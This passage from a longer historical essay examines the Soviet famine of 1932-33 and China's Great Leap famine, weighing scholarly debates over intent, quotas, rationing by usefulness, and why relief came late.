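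No Soviet records give famine deaths by ethnicity, so all these results are inferences about people from data on places. Suppose one district is 80 percent Ukrainian and has 68 deaths per 1,000 people, while another is 20 percent Ukrainian and has 32. We would see these rates if Ukrainians everywhere died at 80 per 1,000 and others at 20, which would mean the famine singled out Ukrainians as individuals. We would also see them if everyone in the first district, Ukrainian or not, died at 68 per 1,000 and everyone in the second at 32, which would mean the famine hit harder where more Ukrainians lived. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume the first explanation when the data fit both.

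The Ukrainian share of the rural population, as estimated from censuses, fell after 1933 in the areas where it had been high, and it never recovered. This suggests that the people who died there were not mainly non-Ukrainians. But the estimates are imprecise, and migration or people changing how they described themselves could also have lowered the share. The victims' ethnicity matters less for judging policy, because quotas and blacklists applied to farms, villages and districts. A state could discriminate against Ukrainians by treating their villages more harshly, without checking anyone's ethnicity.

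Naumenko, one of the study's three authors, writes that statistics cannot show whether the bias came from Stalin, local officials or both.

### What did Stalin intend?

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) made the best-known case that the famine was an act of terror against Ukraine. Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) also treats it as deliberate. The historian Andrea Graziosi argues that the Bolsheviks could not control agriculture without breaking the Ukrainian peasants, the largest group on the best grain land.

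The best evidence for this view is how policy changed in the autumn of 1932. Werth argues that Stalin then began to blame the procurement crisis on Ukrainian nationalists inside the party and deliberately made the famine worse. In December the leadership ordered officials in Ukraine to crush nationalist "sabotage" of procurement. It also abandoned its policy of promoting Ukrainian language and culture. The police arrested some 200,000 people in Ukraine in 1932-33. Officials also blacklisted villages in the Volga region, another major source of grain, but the commission that Moscow sent there softened some of the harshest measures that local officials had proposed. Up to 5 percent of people died on the lower Volga, compared with 10 to 12 percent in Ukrainian areas. Confiscating a starving family's last food also seems unlikely to have helped the state meet its grain quota.

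Ukraine's parliament declared the famine a genocide in 2006, and Russia's parliament rejected the charge in 2008. Under the 1948 United Nations convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Showing that Stalin wanted grain and obedience and did not care how many Ukrainians died would not be enough. Historians have found no document in which he orders a famine or states an intent to destroy Ukrainians as a group, although he could have had that intent without writing it down.

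Davies and Wheatcroft think the Soviet leaders were struggling with a crisis they had partly caused but had neither expected nor wanted. Their best evidence is that Stalin's government made concessions, repeatedly cutting the procurement plan and reducing grain exports from 613,000 tons in the first half of 1932 to 223,000 in the first half of 1933. A government that wanted people to starve would have had no reason to do either. The historian Stephan Merl asked why the government would deliberately starve poor peasants and former Red fighters, who were among its supporters. Davies and Wheatcroft still hold Stalin responsible, and call his policies towards the peasants ruthless and brutal.

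Mark Tauger, a historian of Soviet farming, argues in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933* (2024) that weather, pests and plant disease were the central cause of the famine. One archival source describes rust, a fungus that attacks grain, as infesting almost the whole of Ukraine. Tauger also notes that the government cut Ukraine's procurement four times, to about half the level of 1931, though he does not claim that this exonerates the government.

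Tauger has shown that the harvest was smaller than the official figures, but his stronger claims are less secure. He once estimated the Soviet harvest of 1932 at only 50 million tons. Davies and Wheatcroft recalculated it from the same farm reports, weighting each region properly, and got 55 to 57 million. *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33* (Penner 1998) quotes a foreign wheat expert who toured the grain regions in the summer of 1932. In the North Caucasus he saw a magnificent field of wheat on a German-managed estate and, across the road, a state farm's field so full of thistles that it would yield perhaps a tenth as much. Both fields had had the same weather. The state took less grain from Ukraine than in 1931, but the harvest had fallen even faster, so it took a slightly larger share. The cut in procurement therefore does not show that the state was lenient.

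In a third account, Soviet leaders decided to let people die only after the harvest had failed. Markevich and colleagues find that the Five-Year Plan, published in 1928, already set out to leave Ukrainian areas with less grain. For the same planned harvest, an all-Ukrainian province was to keep 0.275 kg less per person per day than one with no Ukrainians. The planners expected harvests large enough that people in Ukrainian areas would still have had enough to eat. When the harvests fell short, the leaders had to choose between giving up grain and letting people die, and they kept taking the grain.

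This account fits the evidence best. It explains why the government made concessions and why they fell well short of what the villages needed. It also fits what the leaders knew, since Petrovsky had reported famine before the 1932 harvest, and Davies and Wheatcroft conclude that Stalin was fully informed of its scale. Conquest himself later took a similar position, telling Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that Stalin had not purposely inflicted the famine, but could have prevented it and instead put "Soviet interest" ahead of feeding the starving. It is still unsettled whether, by January 1933, Stalin regarded the deaths in Ukraine as acceptable or as useful in themselves. Closing the border fits either reading, because it trapped starving people and also kept workers on the farms for the spring sowing.

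### Why did their usefulness not protect them?

At least one senior official argued that sparing the peasants was in the state's own interest. Mendel Khataevich, a party secretary in Ukraine, wrote in a pamphlet that the state should take only the farms' surplus grain. Molotov objected. In a letter of November 1932, which Davies and Wheatcroft quote, Khataevich conceded that the workers and the army had to be fed at once. But he maintained that farms must keep enough for their own needs, "otherwise they will not sow and increase production". Molotov called this "fundamentally incorrect, non-Bolshevik" and replied that the needs of the state came before everything else. Khataevich then proposed withdrawing his pamphlet.

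The pattern of deaths suggests that being needed could even be dangerous. Markevich and colleagues found that the link between Ukrainian population and famine deaths was strongest in the provinces that had produced the most grain in 1928, which mattered most to the state's plans. Within provinces, the link was stronger in districts with better land for grain. If the state had protected people according to the value of their work, the link should have been weakest in these places.

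One explanation is that economic leverage lets people harm a ruler as well as giving him a reason to protect them. Peasants who grew the Soviet state's grain could harm it by hiding the crop or working slowly, and many did. Penner argues that their resistance to the 1932 quotas was effective enough for the party to treat it as a declaration of war. In May 1933, when deaths were near their peak, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. A ruler who thinks this way expects to lose more than grain by giving relief, because feeding a village that has not delivered its quota may encourage others to hold theirs back. In the earlier inequality, the value of a peasant's work raises *v*, but the fear of rewarding resistance raises *c*, and *c* can rise by more.

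In provinces with few Ukrainians, higher grain production in 1928 made no measurable difference to famine deaths. Growing more grain seems to have put peasants in danger only where the state also distrusted them. Markevich and colleagues offer some evidence that the state had reason for this distrust. In secret-police reports, resistance increased more steeply with collectivization in the more Ukrainian provinces, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

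They also suggest a less calculating explanation. Moscow could not easily tell a village that had no grain from one that was hiding it. If it distrusted Ukrainians more than others, it would have believed their reports of a failed harvest less often and kept collecting. Many people would then have died because the leadership misjudged how much grain they had, and a better-informed Stalin might have taken less. On either explanation, the state coerced the peasants because it needed their grain, and a government with no use for the harvest would have had little reason to search the villages for it.

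## Who was fed during the Soviet famine, and did usefulness decide it?

The Soviet state took food from the villages, but it also fed the towns throughout the famine and sent some grain back to the villages in 1933. In both cases officials followed written rules, many of which ranked people by the work they did. These rules therefore test labor dependence more directly than the death rates do.

### Rations for the useful

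In the late 1920s the government closed private traders, who had handled more than 80 percent of retail sales, and so became responsible for feeding the towns. It began rationing bread in the winter of 1928-29. The historian Elena Osokina called the resulting system a "hierarchy of consumption", in which people ate according to their value to the state.

Werth describes how officials decided each person's ration. Moscow, Leningrad and the main industrial cities came before other towns. Industrial and railroad workers received more than office workers, who received more than self-employed craftsmen. People with jobs received more than their children and elderly parents. Rations also depended on the type of workplace. A miner or steelworker received more than a textile worker, and a teacher at an industrial institute ate better than one at a classical institute. Senior party members and the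 secret police had a special list, although they did no industrial work, so the top of the hierarchy reflected what Stalin needed to stay in power as well as what he needed for industry.

By the end of 1932 the rationing system covered 40 million people. As grain ran short, officials removed people they considered superfluous from it, including workers' children. In Odesa the number of people entitled to ration cards fell from 470,000 to 360,000 in six months.

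The deaths in Ukraine broadly follow this ranking. About 92 percent of them were rural, and Werth notes that the Donbas, a coal and steel region, was among the areas with the fewest deaths. Even so, demographers estimate that Donetsk province, in the Donbas, lost 54 people per 1,000, compared with 200 in Kyiv province.

More than 300,000 people died in Ukraine's towns, mostly in small and medium-sized ones. Many people there were craftsmen or worked in small factories that the government considered non-essential, which put them in the third and lowest ration category. Officials admitted that in practice these workers got 100 to 150 grams of bread a day and nothing else. In Berdychiv, a town of about 60,000, the police reported 800 deaths in April 1933, a rate that would kill 16 percent of the population in a year.

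The contrast between Berdychiv and the Donbas is good evidence that usefulness mattered. Townspeople in both places depended on the state for bread and differed mainly in what they produced. But the government also had more to fear from unrest in a big industrial center than in a small town of craftsmen, so the contrast does not show how much of the Donbas's protection came from the value of its work.

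Peasants are harder to fit into the hierarchy, because they grew the food that everyone above them ate. Most had no ration, since the state expected them to live on what their farms had left after procurement. The farming calendar may also have made the state less likely to feed them in winter, because it lost little from a peasant's death until the spring sowing, whereas a miner's death reduced coal output immediately.

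Even people who worked directly for the state could starve. In early 1931 only 12 percent of the surviving deported "kulaks" had work, so a commission of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, arranged to send more of them to logging camps, mines and building sites. But in December 1932 officials cut the deportees' rations by 45 to 70 percent. In 1933 one in eight adults, one in five children and half of the infants in the deportees' settlements died. That February a labor camp in Uzbekistan released 2,300 prisoners who were too ill or weak to work, and a third of them were dead by the end of March.

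### From aid to loans

Ukraine had already needed food in the spring of 1932, and Moscow had sent a little. *Evolution of Government Approaches to Food Aid / Loans during the Holodomor* (Yakubovskyi, 2020) traces how the terms then changed. That spring the government lent farms seed but gave them food outright, and Ukrainian officials directed some of it to the farms in the worst condition. On July 15 Ukraine's party leaders announced that farms must return 132,700 tons of seed and food from the new harvest, which turned food that people had already eaten as aid into a debt.

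By 1933 all food from central stocks was a loan. Farms had to repay it in grain that autumn, plus 10 percent for transport and administration. An order of April 3, which Yakubovskyi found in an Odesa archive, applied these terms even to bread for hospital patients.

The food loans were small. Davies and Wheatcroft count 35 decisions, all secret, that released 320,000 tons of grain for food between February and July 1933. In the same months the government released about 1.2 million tons for seed, nearly four times as much. Ukraine's share of the food was roughly 194,000 tons, or about eight kilograms for each of its 25 million rural people. That was about ten days' supply at the official requirement. Only about a third of the food loans was wheat, rye or flour, and much of the rest was grain that farms normally fed to animals.

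In mid-April the government's emergency reserves held almost two million tons of grain, about six times the total of the food loans. The reserves also safeguarded the towns until the harvest, so the government could not have given them all away without risk. But Stalin resisted even a modest withdrawal. When the official in charge proposed using 236,000 tons that he considered surplus to current needs, Stalin wrote "Why?" in the margin and ordered cuts in the number of people receiving rations.

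The first food loans, on February 7, were for workers on state farms and at machine-tractor stations (state depots that supplied collective farms with tractors), and for the most politically active collective farmers. Later loans covered ordinary collective farmers and some peasants outside the collective farms, but officials usually tied the food to a task such as sowing, weeding or growing sugar beet.

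Collective farms recorded each member's work in "labor days". In the North Caucasus, the rules allowed 300 to 500 grams of flour per labor day and nothing for people who stayed away without good reason. Elsewhere, a tractor driver could receive three or four times as much as an unskilled farmer. In the Volga German republic, farmers who exceeded their daily target were to get 50% more bread than usual, and those who fell short were to get half the usual amount. No one was to get bread on rest days.

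Officials applied the same principle to the sick. On March 31 Ukraine's party leaders ordered hospitals in Kyiv province to separate starving patients into those who were recovering and those who were not, and to feed the first group much better so that they could return to work. According to some reports that Werth cites, officials may have inspected starving villagers each morning and fed only those who looked fit for a day's work. In Kharkiv province deaths tended to rise when the sowing ended, because the people who had done the work no longer received food.

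### Did the government want to save only the workers it needed?

Yakubovskyi concludes that usefulness did decide who was fed. In his view, the Soviet leadership meant to keep alive only as many peasants as it needed for production and to let the others die, and he considers this evidence of genocide.

His best evidence concerns villages that broke the rules. At one collective farm near the town of Pryluky, between 70 and 100 people, most of them women, came asking for work because they wanted to eat, though the farm needed only 25 or 30. The farm's kitchen fed people even when bad weather kept them out of the fields, and a visiting official complained that this was using up its stocks. Party leaders in the Pavlohrad district also condemned farms that gave everyone equal shares. These complaints are hard to reconcile with a wish to save as many people as possible in the short run. Officials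 could have replied that equal shares would leave everyone too weak to sow, and that a failed sowing would bring another famine, but that does not explain why they stopped feeding people once the sowing was over.

Davies and Wheatcroft regard the loans as real relief, though far too little. They agree that the main purpose was to get the crops sown, but also describe considerable efforts to feed children regardless of what their parents did. By mid-April 317,000 children in Kyiv province were receiving food through schools, nurseries and hospitals. In May the Politburo sent grain to Crimea specifically for needy children and elderly invalids, who could contribute little or nothing to the harvest. It also sent 600 tons for 67,000 Kazakh refugees, enough to give each person 150 grams a day for two months. But nurseries in Kharkiv province had so little food that they fed children grass, and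 some of the children died. Davies and Wheatcroft could not estimate how many lives the loans saved.

The rules support Yakubovskyi's account of the government's priorities, but not his claim that it had decided in advance how many peasants should survive. He infers from what Ukrainian officials did that Moscow ordered the change from aid to loans in July 1932, but he has found no such order. If the system was meant to keep the best workers alive, it also worked badly. Police checks in Dnipropetrovsk province found that many of the starving were farmers with 300 to 900 labor days, well above the average. Despite the elaborate scales, farms generally seem to have given everyone who turned up the same daily amount of bread.

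Soviet rulers therefore did feed starving people because they needed workers, and did so while some could still recover. But they acted only after hunger had killed many, and they favored people who were still strong enough to work.

### Concessions to people who could make trouble

Workers can threaten a ruler by stopping production or by rebelling, and a strike by hungry people may do both. Railroad workers were an unusually clear case of the first threat, because the state moved its grain by train. The party secretary of Vinnytsia province several times ordered extra food for them to prevent strikes from paralyzing the railroads. In April 1933 the Politburo also allowed workers in Kharkiv, then the capital of Ukraine, to buy five pounds of flour per family at low state prices. In that case the government could have been protecting factory output, public order or both.

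In April 1932, workers lower down the hierarchy went on strike in the Ivanovo region, a textile area northeast of Moscow. Workers in towns such as Vichuga and Teikovo protested after officials removed some groups from the ration system as less useful to the state. Their power came more from the disorder they could cause than from the cloth they made. In May the government reduced its grain procurement plan as part of a brief relaxation of policy towards the peasants. The strikes may have contributed to this, but Davies and Wheatcroft attribute it to the leaders partly recognising how badly farming was doing. The lower plan also helped peasants more directly than it helped strikers, so it is weak evidence that the strikers won anything for themselves.

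Fear of revolt explains what happened along Ukraine's western border better than usefulness does. Peasants there had been at the center of an uprising in March 1930. During the famine the authorities brought in food, and these districts had some of the lowest excess mortality in Ukraine. The value of the peasants' labor can hardly account for this, because they did much the same work as the peasants of central Ukraine, who died in the greatest numbers. But a revolt next to Poland would have been especially dangerous to a government that expected war. The food may not be the only reason fewer people died in the border districts, since Vinnytsia's party secretary reported that peasants outside the collective farms were much better off there than elsewhere in his province.

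The best-known concession came in response to a letter, without any threat. In early April 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about the famine in Veshenskii, his home district in the North Caucasus, and about officials' atrocities there. Stalin received the letter on April 15. The next day the Politburo granted the district 700 tons of grain, and Stalin telegraphed to ask how much more it needed. Sholokhov answered by post, and on April 22, the day his reply arrived, the Politburo agreed to everything he had asked for. Stalin complained that Sholokhov should have sent a telegram because "time was wasted". Stalin also sent investigators, who found Sholokhov's charges justified.

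According to Davies and Wheatcroft, this was the only time the Politburo assigned a specific amount of grain to a single district. The peasants of Veshenskii had no more leverage than their neighbors, but a famous writer spoke for them. Some less famous petitioners did worse. Vinnytsia's party secretary asked for help in March and received none immediately. Bashkiria, a region near the Urals, asked for 5,000 tons in May and got 1,300 after a two-week delay. But when Ukraine's leaders requested about 8,700 tons for four provinces at the end of May, they received 8,200.

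Stalin could evidently send food within days when he chose to. His motive in Sholokhov's case is less clear. He may have wanted to keep a prominent writer on his side, or the letter may have moved him. The letter did not change his opinion of the peasants, whose "silent war" he denounced in his reply.

### Settlers and tractors in place of the dead

The famine left some villages short of workers and others empty, and the government brought in people from elsewhere. In August 1933 it authorized settling 14,000 soldiers and junior officers in the North Caucasus. In October it decided to move 21,000 collective farmers to Ukraine from Ivanovo and other regions that it considered overpopulated. The settlers traveled on trains with mobile kitchens, and a special fund supplied those who were short of food when they arrived. These numbers were very small compared with the millions who had died, but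 they are further evidence against the idea that the government had calculated how many peasants it needed and kept that number alive.

The government also sent tractors. Markevich and colleagues compared the tractor power that provinces received per hectare of farmland, adjusting for how well the land suited grain. Provinces with more Ukrainians, where the famine was worst, received slightly more than others up to 1932 and far more from 1933 to 1939. Their grain output had fallen further than elsewhere and stayed lower for four years, but it caught up by 1936. Their rural population had still not recovered by the 1939 census. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the government used tractors to make up for the lost workers.

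This is plausible, but tractors also replaced the draft animals lost during collectivization. Davies and Wheatcroft calculate that even with the new tractors, the total power available for plowing and hauling fell by almost a quarter between 1928 and 1932, so more tractors could have raised output in Ukraine even if nobody had died. The tractors may also have served a political purpose, since the stations that owned them had new political departments, staffed partly by secret policemen and soldiers, which supervised the surrounding farms.

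Surplus labor could also explain the recovery of the harvest. If a village had more workers than its land required, as in the earlier worked example, the survivors could have restored much of the output without a machine for every person lost. The comparison between provinces cannot separate the effect of tractors from that of spare labor. It also relies on official harvest figures after 1933, so it would be misleading if officials exaggerated more in Ukrainian areas than elsewhere.

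The large shift to tractors came only from 1933, and that spring officials were still feeding starving people so that they could sow by hand and with horses. The timing therefore also doesn't suggest that Soviet leaders let peasants die because they expected machines to replace them. Any protection the peasants' work gave them depended on how much grain the state would lose if they died, but the harvest recovered within about three years without those who had died.

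## Why did China's famine continue after its leaders knew, and what ended it?

According to Meng and colleagues, Mao Zedong warned party members in 1957 not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he believed had turned Soviet peasants against their government. Two years later, his government took a record share of a falling harvest.

### The communes and their grain

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Kasahara and Li (2017), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how the party merged farming cooperatives of 20 to 200 households into 24,000 communes of about 5,000 households each. Membership was compulsory, and communes paid nothing extra for hard work. Survivors remember large free meals in the communal kitchens at first, but when the kitchens ran out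 of food, families had no grain of their own to eat.

Officials also moved labor and land out of farming to serve industry. Grain output fell 15 percent in 1959, and in 1960 and 1961 it was about 70 percent of the 1958 level. Meanwhile, procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959. Grain exports more than doubled over the same two years, from 1.9 to 4.1 million tons, because the government wanted to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment. Kasahara and Li calculate that the 9.6 million tons exported during the Leap could have fed between 16.7 and 38.9 million people for three years, depending on how much each person ate.

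Hungry people tried to reach the cities, where there was more food. Militiamen stopped most of them on the roads and at transport hubs, then arrested and beat them, according to the *London Review of Books* review of *Tombstone*, a history of the famine by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng.

### Why do estimates of the deaths differ so much?

Most estimates of excess deaths lie between 16.5 million, from the demographer Ansley Coale, and 45 million, from the historian Frank Dikötter. The estimates depend heavily on the normal death rate each author assumes. China had about 630 million people, so lowering the assumed rate by one per thousand adds about 1.9 million deaths to a three-year total.

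*Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) explains that Dikötter reached his figure by raising the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million by half, because party archives recorded more deaths than the local histories Cao had used. Dikötter also assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low because the rate was probably about 25 per thousand just after the 1949 revolution. If the communists had really cut it to 10 within a decade, they would have saved over 30 million lives before the famine began. Dikötter's figure includes people whom officials beat to death or drove to suicide, but Ó Gráda regards his numbers for these deaths as weakly supported guesses.

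Death rates differed greatly from place to place. In 1960 the official death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui province but 18.4 in neighboring Jiangsu. Within Anhui, Ó Gráda reports, the famine raised the death rate by 260 percent in the towns and almost eightfold in the countryside. Most victims seem to have died of starvation rather than disease, which is unusual for a famine. One likely reason is that the same government had nearly eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera in the years before the Leap.

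### How a fertile province could starve

Meng and colleagues estimate from the 1959 harvest that rural China kept 2,329 calories of food per person per day after procurement, almost three times the 804 needed to prevent mass death. The 804 figure is an average over adults, children and the elderly. The estimate probably overstates the margin. It counts all retained grain as food, though farms also needed seed and animal feed, and Ó Gráda warns that the harvest figures may still contain exaggerations or refer to unhusked grain. But the state would have had to take 73 percent of the harvest, about three times the reported share, to reduce the average to 804 calories.

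If the average was adequate, some places must have had far less than others. Meng and colleagues blame how the government set its quotas. It tried to take everything a place produced beyond what people needed for food and seed, so it took a larger share where the land was better. It also fixed each quota before the harvest, based on output from two or more years earlier, because checking a past harvest often took more than a year. When a harvest fell short, the quota stayed the same and the villages bore the whole loss.

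The government kept grain quotas fixed because local officials often reported less grain than they had so that they could keep some of it. Under a fixed quota, they gained nothing by lying about the current harvest.

An invented example shows how such a system can starve the more productive of two provinces. The provinces have equal populations, and each needs 70 units of grain to prevent mass death. The government wants to leave 120 units in each, enough for people to do heavy work. Both harvests then fall a fifth short of what the government expected.

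| | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 160 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 180 | 40 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 128 |
| Quota as a share of the actual harvest | 75% | 31% |
| Grain left | 60 | 88 |
| Grain needed to prevent mass death | 70 | 70 |

The fertile province grows almost twice as much as the poor one, but its people starve because a fifth of a larger harvest is a bigger loss, 60 units compared with 32. Together the provinces still have 148 units, 8 more than they need. If the government moved 10 units of the quota from the fertile province to the poor one, nobody would starve and the towns would receive as much as before.

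To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues reconstructed the harvests of 19 provinces from weather, soil, land area and rural population, because officials had lied about output. During the famine, provinces that grew 10 percent more grain per person had about 1 to 1.4 percent more deaths, a link that did not exist in normal years. Mortality also rose with the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the actual harvest. Where there was no gap, the model predicts about 10 deaths per thousand people, roughly the rate before the famine. On this basis, the quota system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths, depending on which other factors the analysis includes. That share includes deaths caused by late relief, which the data cannot separate from deaths caused by excessive quotas.

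Kasahara and Li criticize the analysis for comparing only 19 provinces without allowing for lasting differences between them. They collected death rates for individual counties and estimated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if one thing at a time had been as it was in 1957:

| What stays as it was in 1957 | Reduction in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
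| Grain output | 45% |
| Rules linking quotas to past and current output | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. For example, a high quota causes more deaths when the harvest is small. The 27 percent for the rules most closely matches the mechanism of Meng and colleagues and is somewhat below their range. Exports also did less harm in counties near a railroad or with more party members, perhaps because provincial officials could verify reported shortages there.

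Two other findings complicate the explanation. Ó Gráda notes that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell most. This may be compatible with more deaths in productive provinces, since a province could grow a lot of grain and still be poor. The system was also not completely rigid. Kung and Zhou point out in *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China* (2020) that provinces that had met their quotas could send "resale grain" back to hungry counties.

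### Ambitious and frightened officials

Officials sometimes took more grain than the system required, which rigid quotas do not explain. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attribute this to ambition. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were alternates, one rank below, and stood to gain much more from promotion. Provinces under alternates had about 3 percent more excess procurement. Kung and Chen estimate that political rank alone explains 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

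That figure is no longer reliable, because in 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that errors in it may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in procurement between these leaders was three times as large as the average difference between full and alternate members. But a provincial leader's rank cannot explain differences within a province, and death rates in Sichuan's counties ranged from 8 to 109 per thousand. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses such county data to argue against placing the responsibility squarely on Mao and the party leadership, though he agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly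 to the deaths.

There is better evidence that officials acted out of fear. In 1957 the party began a campaign against "rightists", which punished nearly half a million people, including many local officials who had criticized its policies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares about 1,400 counties. Where the campaign had punished more people, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died in the famine. To test whether the purge was the cause, He and Wu look at counties the communists had captured slightly later in the civil war, where the purge was harsher. These counties also had more famine deaths, although they may have differed in other ways.

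### Did the state keep its workers alive?

Old people and young children died at the highest rates, and working-age adults at the lowest. The 1990 census shows part of this pattern, with a larger share missing among people who were about five or younger when the famine began than among those who were older children.

We would expect working-age adults to survive more often if the state fed people according to their usefulness, and there is some evidence that it did. *Great Leap famine, 1958-62 (Urban Perspective)* reports that rations in the cities depended partly on age and type of employment. But hunger kills small children and old people first even when nobody ranks them, and healthy adults are better able to search for food, so the survival of working-age adults alone doesn't show that the state protected workers. Better evidence would be that people of the same age ate more if their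 work was more valuable, or that the gap in survival between age groups was wider in China than in famines where the state did not control the food. If Meng and colleagues are right that productive regions suffered most, a community's productivity did not protect its members.

### What the leaders knew, and what happened at Lushan

Reports of hunger reached Beijing long before the worst year of the famine. In April 1958, before the communes existed, the party's central office circulated telephone reports of severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein describes them in his 2013 review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents edited by Zhou Xun. That October, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan province. Bernstein's 2006 article *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*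 recounts that in late autumn Mao condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. Mao recognized that officials did this because they feared being called rightists. He demanded that they stop the abuses, but he would not give up the Great Leap Forward.

At a party conference in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. He also said that when food was short, it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks Mao was exaggerating, as he often did, and points out that he was soon worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. In an April 26 memo quoted in The Concord Review's *Great Famine* (2025), Mao advised planting more melons and vegetables, and eating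 less in quiet times and more in busy ones.

In July 1959 the party leaders met at Lushan. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he expected the Central Committee to moderate its radical policies. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, cautiously criticized the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Ó Gráda notes that Peng objected less to the famine than to the follies of the Leap's first months. But he was the only senior leader known to have voiced concern about a possible famine. Meng and colleagues think that if the others had believed him, lower procurement that autumn could have saved lives.

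Mao treated the letter as an attack. In a speech on July 23, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he insisted that "the masses still support us" and that any estrangement had lasted only a few months. Peng and his allies lost their posts. In September Peng wrote to Mao again, in a letter also printed in the *Selected Works*, to thank him for his patience and condemn his own "bourgeois world outlook".

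Peng's protest was the closest this famine came to an early elite defection, and it made matters worse. Mao revived the Leap and began a new campaign in which the party labelled 3.65 million officials rightists. By May 1961, 70 percent of these accusations had proved false. In the 1959-60 procurement season, the state took a record 39.7 percent of the grain crop. The share it kept after reselling grain to the villages, 28 percent, was also a record.

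Officials who had falsely reported large harvests now had to find the grain. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, county leaders tortured village officials to make them reveal hidden stores, and those officials then tortured peasants. One commune's party secretary announced that any official who refused to take part in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 percent of the people in that commune died.

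Fear also kept bad news from reaching higher officials. A county party secretary in Guizhou province ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One of them, addressed to Mao, described exaggerated harvests and mass starvation, and its author ended up doing hard labor. China had no opposition or free press to carry such reports instead, a lack that is central to Sen's contrast between China and India.

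Historians disagree about how much Mao knew during the worst months, in the winter and spring of 1959-60. Ó Gráda thinks the leaders discovered the scale of the disaster late because of the closed system they had created. He calls this "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" and distinguishes it from knowingly starving millions. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* is harsher. It argues that Mao had learned in 1958 what the Leap did to peasants, so he should have known that reviving it would kill at least as many people. The two views are compatible, because Mao may not have known how many people were dying in early 1960, but he knew that the policy had starved people before, and he had punished those who warned him.

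In spring 1960 Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths, but he applied too little pressure to stop them. In October he received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, or 14 percent of its population. Bernstein writes that the report deeply shocked him, but according to The Concord Review, Mao wrote a short memo asking two colleagues to discuss the matter and made no move to relax procurement. He did order investigations, which blamed local officials.

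### The retreat of 1960-62

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It cut city rations and sent recently arrived workers back to their villages. In August the leadership decided to buy grain from the West, and it soon signed large contracts with Canada and Australia. China, previously a net exporter of grain, became a net importer in 1961 and remained one for decades.

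In 1961 the state also sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. Meng and colleagues report that it used up 30 million tons of reserves, about three times what it had exported during the Leap. If this figure is right, the government had held a great deal of food while people starved. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the shortages in the largest cities in 1960.

Much of the relief consisted of letting people feed themselves. Households could again store and cook their own food and grow strips of sweet potatoes, and officials often ignored black markets. Anhui went further and let individual households farm commune land under contract. According to the historians Teiwes and Sun, the party's regional chief, Ke Qingshi, told Anhui it could try the method but should not popularize it.

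Figures from Meng and colleagues for their 19 provinces show how procurement changed:

| Harvest year | Grain output (million tons) | Net share procured | Grain left per rural person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 285 kg |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 289 kg |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 237 kg |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 221 kg |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 212 kg |
| 1962 | 115 | 15% | 234 kg |

People live mainly on the previous year's harvest, so the 1959 harvest fed the countryside in 1960, when the most people died. The next two harvests left even less grain per rural person, but mortality fell in 1961 and was back to normal in 1962. Better harvests therefore cannot explain why the famine ended. Grain must have been distributed more evenly, or people must have found more food that the figures don't count. Deaths may also have fallen partly because the weakest people had already died, but others would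 have kept dying if starvation had continued on the scale of 1960.

In January 1962 the party called officials to Beijing for the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, repeated a judgment he had heard from peasants in his home province, that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. He conceded that many details in Peng's letter had been accurate but still upheld Peng's condemnation. The conference made it easier to admit the failure and continue the retreat, but it did not end the famine, because the main concessions were already in place and death rates had fallen.

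### Why did the leaders change course?

The timing suggests that shortages in the cities mattered most at first. From late spring 1960, Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin were severely short of grain. Teiwes and Sun write that Prime Minister Zhou Enlai asked Anhui to send them some, although it was among the worst-hit provinces. The government began returning workers to the villages that summer, and it decided to import grain two months before the Xinyang report. Villagers had been dying in enormous numbers since the winter, but the government changed policy when the cities were in danger too. Imports then allowed it to feed the cities while taking less grain from the villages.

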